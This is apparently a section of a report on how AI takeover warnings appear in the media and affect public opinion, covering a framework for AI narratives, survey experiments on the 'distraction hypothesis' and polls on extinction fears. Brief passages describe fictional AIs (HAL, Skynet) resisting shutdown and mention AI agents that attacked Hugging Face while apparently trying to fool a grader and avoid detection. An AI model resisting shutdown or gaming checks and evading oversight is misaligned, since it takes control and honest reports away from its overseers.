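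Science fiction has a similarly mixed effect. Benj Edwards, a technology journalist quoted by Freethink, says everyone has grown up with stories about AI taking over and learned to expect it. In the newspapers that Anthis and colleagues studied, the words closest to "dystopia" were mostly terms for science fiction. Pictures of metal skeletons with red eyes suggest that the danger comes from hatred and will be easy to recognise, but people who make the takeover argument reject both ideas.

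The stories behind the pictures are sometimes closer to the argument than the pictures are. In *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), the computer HAL kills members of its crew after learning that they plan to disconnect it, and explains that the mission is too important for them to jeopardise. The argument gives a similar reason why an AI might resist being switched off, which is that it could not then achieve its goal. In the *Terminator* films, the military computer Skynet also attacks when people try to turn it off. But these plots are not evidence that real systems will act that way, and people who have seen the films may dismiss the warning as fiction.

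### Morris's framework and the CBS explainer

Morris, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, offers readers a framework called VET for sorting what they hear about AI along three dimensions. Valence is how good or bad a speaker thinks AI is, including its effects and any motives the speaker attributes to it. Effectiveness is how well the speaker thinks AI works. Trajectory is how fast the speaker expects AI to improve, spread and change society. She uses these dimensions to describe four common stories about AI in the American media.

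| Story | Valence | Effectiveness | Trajectory | One of Morris's examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hype | Positive | Strong | Fast | Altman's essay *The Gentle Singularity* |
| Doom | Negative | Strong | Fast | Yudkowsky and Soares's book |
| Denial | Negative | Weak | Slow | Bender and Hanna's *The AI Con* |
| Normalcy | Neutral to positive | Moderate | Slow | Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology* |

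Morris thinks all four exaggerate something. In her view, Doom makes unlikely events seem likely, Denial leaves out what AI can already do, and Normalcy understates the speed of change, which may leave people unprepared. Hype and Doom differ only in whether the predicted outcome is good or bad, which is why Altman could sign the extinction statement and also write one of the essays she lists under Hype.

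The headline of a September explainer by CBS News, *Humans are "close to being outsmarted" by superintelligence, AI expert says*, belongs to Doom because its valence is negative and it presents AI as strong and arriving soon. The article includes more varied views. Max Tegmark, the expert in the headline, says that in a completely unrestrained race the chance of losing control within a few decades is well above 50%. Darrell West of the Brookings Institution expects AI to take years, if not decades, to match human skills across the board, which is close to Normalcy. Melanie Mitchell doubts that superintelligence is close but praises what AI has done for weather forecasting and drug design, so she doesn't fit Denial. In the framework's terms, these experts differ mainly on effectiveness and trajectory, and none of them says that losing control would be acceptable.

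A reader could place the CBS article correctly on all three of Morris's dimensions and still miss two things they need to know. The article cites a petition against superintelligence from the Future of Life Institute, which Tegmark co-founded, but introduces him only as an MIT professor. It also says the agents that attacked Hugging Face acted in ways that seemed designed to avoid detection, though investigators had found that the agents were mostly trying to fool a grader that did not exist.

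The argument about bias also fits poorly into the framework. Morris puts concern about discrimination under Denial, alongside the belief that AI barely works, and finds it odd that people call AI ineffective but fear its rapid adoption. But a program that works badly can do harm if employers trust it, and even one that works well can discriminate, as the hospital software Obermeyer studied did.

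## What audiences take from the warnings

Many people who want companies and governments to deal with discrimination first also believe that warnings about AI takeover draw attention or resources away from present harms. This is the distraction hypothesis. It can mean that individuals worry less about biased software once they have heard that AI might kill them, that newspapers and legislatures spend less time on the subject, or that money and staff go elsewhere. One of these could be true without the others. For example, voters might stay just as worried about hiring software while their legislature spent a whole session on superintelligence.

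### Five headlines and 10,800 people

The best test of how the warnings affect individuals is *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), by Hoes and Gilardi, two political scientists in Zurich. They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024, with 3,000 Americans in the first, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in the second, and 4,800 Americans in the third. They preregistered all three, recording their hypotheses in advance so that they could not pick convenient ones afterwards.

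Three groups of participants each read five headlines with short opening texts. One group read about existential risks, another about immediate harms such as discrimination and misinformation, and the third about AI's benefits. A control group read nothing. To keep the style constant, the researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the manner of the New York Times.

Participants then rated statements about AI's dangers and benefits. The first experiment asked how likely AI was to cause a problem or be capable of causing it. Hoes and Gilardi realised that this question combined different judgements, so they added separate questions about how likely each outcome was within ten years and how significant its impact would be.

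The table gives the effect of the existential headlines. The *p*-value is the chance of seeing a difference at least this large if the headlines had no effect, and researchers usually look for a value below 0.05. Hoes and Gilardi tested 69 hypotheses. About three would fall below 0.05 by chance even if no headline had any effect, so they also calculated stricter *p*-values, adjusted for the number of tests.

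| What participants rated | Experiment | Scale | Change | Adjusted *p* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | 0.00 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | 0.00 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
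| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The headlines made participants somewhat more inclined to think AI could cause a catastrophe. A rise of a quarter of a point is equivalent to one person in four moving up one step while everyone else stays put. This fear does not appear to have reduced concern about present harms, since only one of the changes in the lower rows is negative.

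In the second experiment, people who had read about catastrophe thought immediate harms would matter less if they happened, but this result narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. The third experiment was larger and found no such drop. A rough calculation from its published figures puts the true change between a fall of 0.2 points and a rise of 0.4, so a large distraction effect on this measure is unlikely but a small one remains possible.

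Participants in the third experiment thought AI was more likely to cause immediate harm than existential harm, regardless of what they had read. Surprisingly, they rated the impact of the two about equally, even though existential harm can mean human extinction. The rating scale may partly explain this, because someone who gives mass unemployment an 8 out of 10 can rate extinction only two points higher.

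In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes says that discussion of long-term risks is "not automatically occurring at the expense of alertness to present problems". The qualifier "automatically" is warranted because reading five headlines in one sitting is very different from following the news for three years, and the researchers report no later check on whether the effect lasted. Participants could also give every danger a high rating, whereas an editor has to choose which stories go on the front page.

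### News coverage and legislation

Almost twice as many newspaper articles covered discrimination as existential risk, which gives little support to the idea that takeover stories had crowded out others by late 2024. Legislators also worked on present harms. Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) report in *Local US officials’ views on the impacts and governance of AI* that the number of AI bills proposed in Congress rose from 88 in 2022 to 181 in 2023, the year of the pause letter and the extinction statement. State legislators introduced 191 bills, more than five times as many as the year before, and enacted 14. Three states passed laws on AI in law enforcement, six limited its use in profiling people, and three dealt with deepfakes and other AI-generated material in political advertising.

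These figures show that interest in present harms did not collapse. They can't show how many bills there would have been without the warnings, because ChatGPT had just made everything about AI more newsworthy.

Swoboda and colleagues tried to test the hypothesis as a chain of reasoning. In their reconstruction, its first premise is that talk of existential risk has four effects:

1. It increases hype and investment in AI.
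2. Technology executives dominate the policy debate and argue for self-regulation.
3. AI companies steer public discussion towards future risks.
4. Politicians concentrate their bills on future AI.

The second premise is that these effects distract from the harm AI does today. For each effect, Swoboda and colleagues asked whether it occurs, whether the warnings cause it, and whether it would distract anyone.

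Swoboda and colleagues accept that investment soared, with funding for generative AI growing almost eightfold from its 2022 level to $25.2 billion, but they think ChatGPT explains both the money and the worry. Executives are prominent in the debate, as they were in debates about tobacco and energy, where they usually played risks down. Swoboda and colleagues found little evidence that companies are steering the discussion, and they point out that Google's chief executive called the biased output of the company's image generator "unacceptable" and took the feature offline. Among politicians, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on deepfakes and vetoed one aimed at catastrophic risks.

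Swoboda and colleagues conclude that the hypothesis is largely unsupported, but allow for some trade-offs. For example, removing prejudice from training data may do nothing to prevent a takeover. Their evidence is mostly individual decisions, and critics could cite others that support the opposite view. One of the seven researchers also works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against superintelligence. But they are right that the burden of proof lies with those who claim that the warnings caused the neglect.

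Events in 2026 fit the second effect better than the examples from 2024 did. After that September's warnings, President Trump met technology leaders at the White House and said they had signed a "constitution" to police themselves, according to ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026). The executives had the president's attention, and the result was self-regulation, much as the critics feared. But Trump had also called the warnings a "hoax", so it is hard to argue that fear of takeover distracted him. His administration's retreat from disparate impact, which the applicants suing Workday rely on, began in 2025, before these warnings.

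### Money and staff

For funding, Swoboda and colleagues rely on a 2023 review by Grunewald, who looked at policy, internet searches and grants after that spring's warnings. The grants had grown. In August 2023 the Ford Foundation gave Buolamwini's Algorithmic Justice League $1.33 million over three years, nearly four times as much per year as its 2021 grant. It gave Gebru's institute, DAIR, $1.1 million over two years, after an earlier grant of $1 million over three years. That November, ten American foundations promised more than $200 million for work on present harms.

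This is good evidence that foundations did not abandon the subject immediately. But foundations take months to approve a grant, so some of these decisions may predate the warnings. The sums might also have been even larger without the warnings, and the figures end in 2023.

Work on AI takeover and work on discrimination by AI may compete most directly for staff. A legislature can pass two laws and a foundation can raise its budget, but a young researcher who spends five years on controlling superintelligence can't spend them auditing hospital software. Neither Hoes and Gilardi nor Swoboda and colleagues studied careers. A proper test would track graduates and grants in both fields, starting before 2023, and estimate where the people working on takeover would otherwise have gone. If most of them would have joined AI companies to make models more capable, research on discrimination has lost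 very little.

### One danger at a time, or several

Americans' apparent fear of extinction depends heavily on how pollsters ask about it. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (September 2026) found that 73% were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. That question covered only one danger. When respondents to the same poll had to choose, more worried about humans using AI to harm humanity than about AI agents doing so by themselves.

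The ABC News poll, taken from 9 to 13 October, asked people to rate several dangers. The most common worry was AI hacking secure computers, which 73% rated a high risk, followed by the loss of many jobs at 65% and greater economic inequality at 54%. Only 33% saw a high risk of extinction. The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) gives the results of a mid-September Politico survey that asked for degrees of risk.

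| Poll, 2026 | Question, in brief | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac University Poll, September | How concerned are you that AI could threaten human survival? | 38% very, 35% somewhat |
| Politico, reported by The Blaze, September | How great is the risk that AI will destroy humanity? | 17% almost certain, 20% significant, 26% moderate |
| ABC News, October | How great is the risk of human extinction? (one of several dangers) | 33% high |
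| Quinnipiac University Poll, September | Which concerns you more, people using AI to harm humanity or autonomous AI agents harming it? | 52% people, 33% agents |

The first three rows are closer than they look. The share giving a strong answer was 38% in the first, 37% in the second (adding "almost certain" to "significant") and 33% in the third. So about a third of American adults, or slightly more, seem seriously worried about extinction, and another quarter to a third have a milder worry. A headline figure of 73% combines the two groups.

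Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, reads the 73% as the share who believe there is a risk to humanity's survival. That goes a little beyond the question, since people can be somewhat concerned about something they think will almost certainly never happen. His main finding, that more people are negative about AI than positive, is better supported, because it held in all five random-sample surveys he compared. In June, the Pew Research Center found that 52% of respondents were more concerned than excited and 9% were more excited than concerned, a ratio of more than five to one, up from about two to one in 2021.

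Pew asked its question before the attack on Hugging Face, so neither that attack nor the warnings of September can explain the result. The attack and the warnings do not seem to have changed opinion much on another measure. Quinnipiac found that 55% of respondents in March and 53% in September expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives. But that month YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) described concern as growing fast. Both could be right if people became more afraid for the world without expecting more harm in their own daily lives.

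The poll result closest to a gradual loss of control has had less attention than the results on extinction. In the ABC News poll, 62% saw a high risk of people losing the ability to make their own decisions without AI, almost twice the share who saw a high risk of extinction. The question was about individuals' dependence on AI, not institutions', but the result suggests that many people would recognise the same problem in a hospital that can no longer buy its own gloves without AI.

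Democrats and Republicans also differ less over keeping AI under human control than over other questions about AI. Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, reports that in late September about eight in ten in each party thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. The parties differed more on whether AI was developing too quickly, which 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans believed, and on extinction, where 40% of Democrats and 24% of Republicans saw a high risk.

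The polls didn't include discrimination among the dangers, and economic inequality is a poor substitute for it, so they can't show whether Americans worry more about takeover or about biased software. The Zurich experiments come closer, but they used paid volunteers from an online panel. Random assignment makes comparisons between their groups fair, but it doesn't make the groups typical of the country. Roser left such panels out of his comparison for this reason. In one poll of volunteers, 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust is a myth, while Pew got 3% from a random sample.

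Even in a random sample, people may interpret the same question differently. Tahaei, Wilkinson and colleagues (2024), in *Surveys Considered Harmful?*, reviewed 44 papers with public surveys about AI and found that in 38 of them, researchers got no feedback from participants while designing the questions. A phrase such as "autonomous AI agents" may suggest a shopping assistant to one person and a killer robot to another. A truck driver from Minnesota, interviewed about the AP-NORC poll that Labow describes, brought up *The Terminator*.

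### What a three-minute text can change

A poll that finds people worried about AI can't show that warnings caused the worry. To find that out, researchers have to choose at random who sees a warning and who doesn't, as Hoes and Gilardi did. Their headlines raised belief that AI is capable of causing a catastrophe by the equivalent of six or seven points on a 0-to-100 scale, based on answers to five-point questions.

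Asking people whether something changed their minds produces much larger numbers. Wilson, who wants to build a mass movement for AI safety, had 100 Americans each read one of four texts, which took about three minutes on average. Afterwards, 79 said they were more concerned about catastrophic risks, including 21 who said "much more", and about 80 said they were more in favour of federal regulation.

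Wilson had no comparison group that read nothing, and did not measure anyone's concern beforehand. Twenty of the 100 participants were Wilson's friends and family, who had been hearing about AI risks for months. People who are asked how a warning affected them right after reading it can easily guess the hoped-for answer. Any survey that asks viewers whether a video persuaded them has the same weakness, however many viewers it includes.

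Wilson assigned readers to the four texts at random, so the texts can be compared with one another. A story about gradual loss of control raised reported concern the most, by an average of 1.88, and an explanation of why AI would seek instrumental subgoals raised it the least, by 1.24. With about 25 readers for each text, differences of this size could easily be due to chance (*p* = 0.18). Wilson also cites an effect size of 0.228 as proof that reading had a moderate impact. But that statistic measures how far the four texts' averages differed from each other, and it would be zero if all four had raised concern by the same amount, however large.

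The pilot is still a good reason to test the gradual story on more people, especially because broadcasters seldom tell it. Neither Wilson nor Hoes and Gilardi compared a video with a text, compared a warning from Hinton with the same warning from the head of an AI company, or followed up with participants a month later. A campaign deciding whether to pay for another video can therefore learn little from either study about what the video would achieve.

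### Action, fatalism or distrust

Public support for AI rules is high, whether or not alarm is the cause. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 86% supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development. Most people wanted less than a ban. Given four options, 47% chose slowing down and 30% chose stopping work on powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) likewise found that Americans wanted to slow AI but not stop it.

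Fear of extinction can explain only part of the support for safety standards. Since 38% of the population were very concerned about human survival, at least 48% must support the standards without being very concerned about it. Many of them may be thinking of their jobs or of hackers. This undercuts campaigners' assumption that people must accept the takeover argument before they will support safety standards, and it suggests that people worried about present harms have a large audience too.

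Telling a pollster that you support a rule also commits you to nothing. Hoes and Gilardi recorded whether participants would sign a petition for responsible AI development, which is a little closer to action, but the results they discuss are the ratings. Despite their alarm, most people do not regard AI as bad for them personally. In the October poll, 57% called AI bad for society, but 50% said it was good for them.

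Fatalism is harder to detect. Ron Theusch, a truck driver, told the Associated Press that his main worry was losing his job to self-driving trucks. Of AI in general he said, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it" (Los Angeles Times, *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*, 2026). He evidently held both fears, contrary to the distraction hypothesis, but saw no way to act on the larger one. One interview can't show how common this is.

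In a 2023 survey by the research group Rethink Priorities, according to Wilson, 67% of American adults thought AI was at least moderately likely to become more intelligent than people, and 72% worried about AI little or not at all. At least 39% therefore held both views. Wilson infers that they had not understood what superior intelligence would mean. But they may have expected it to be friendly or a long way off, or decided that worrying was useless. Each of these explanations would need a different response.

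Distrust is easier to document. In the September poll, 74% of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. In the AP-NORC poll, 39% thought neither party could be trusted to handle AI well, and the figure was 49% in October, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*, which reprints the ABC News story. The questions may have differed, so distrust did not necessarily rise. The warnings may have added to the distrust, but so may unpopular data centres, lost jobs and a general dislike of politicians.

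Distrust could also lead to opposite reactions. Someone who distrusts Altman and Amodei may want inspectors in their laboratories, or may dismiss their warnings as advertising. A voter who wants strict rules but trusts neither party to write them may not vote. A randomised trial could begin to separate these reactions by giving some people only a warning and others the same warning plus a specific action to take, such as writing to a legislator about a particular bill, and counting the letters sent.
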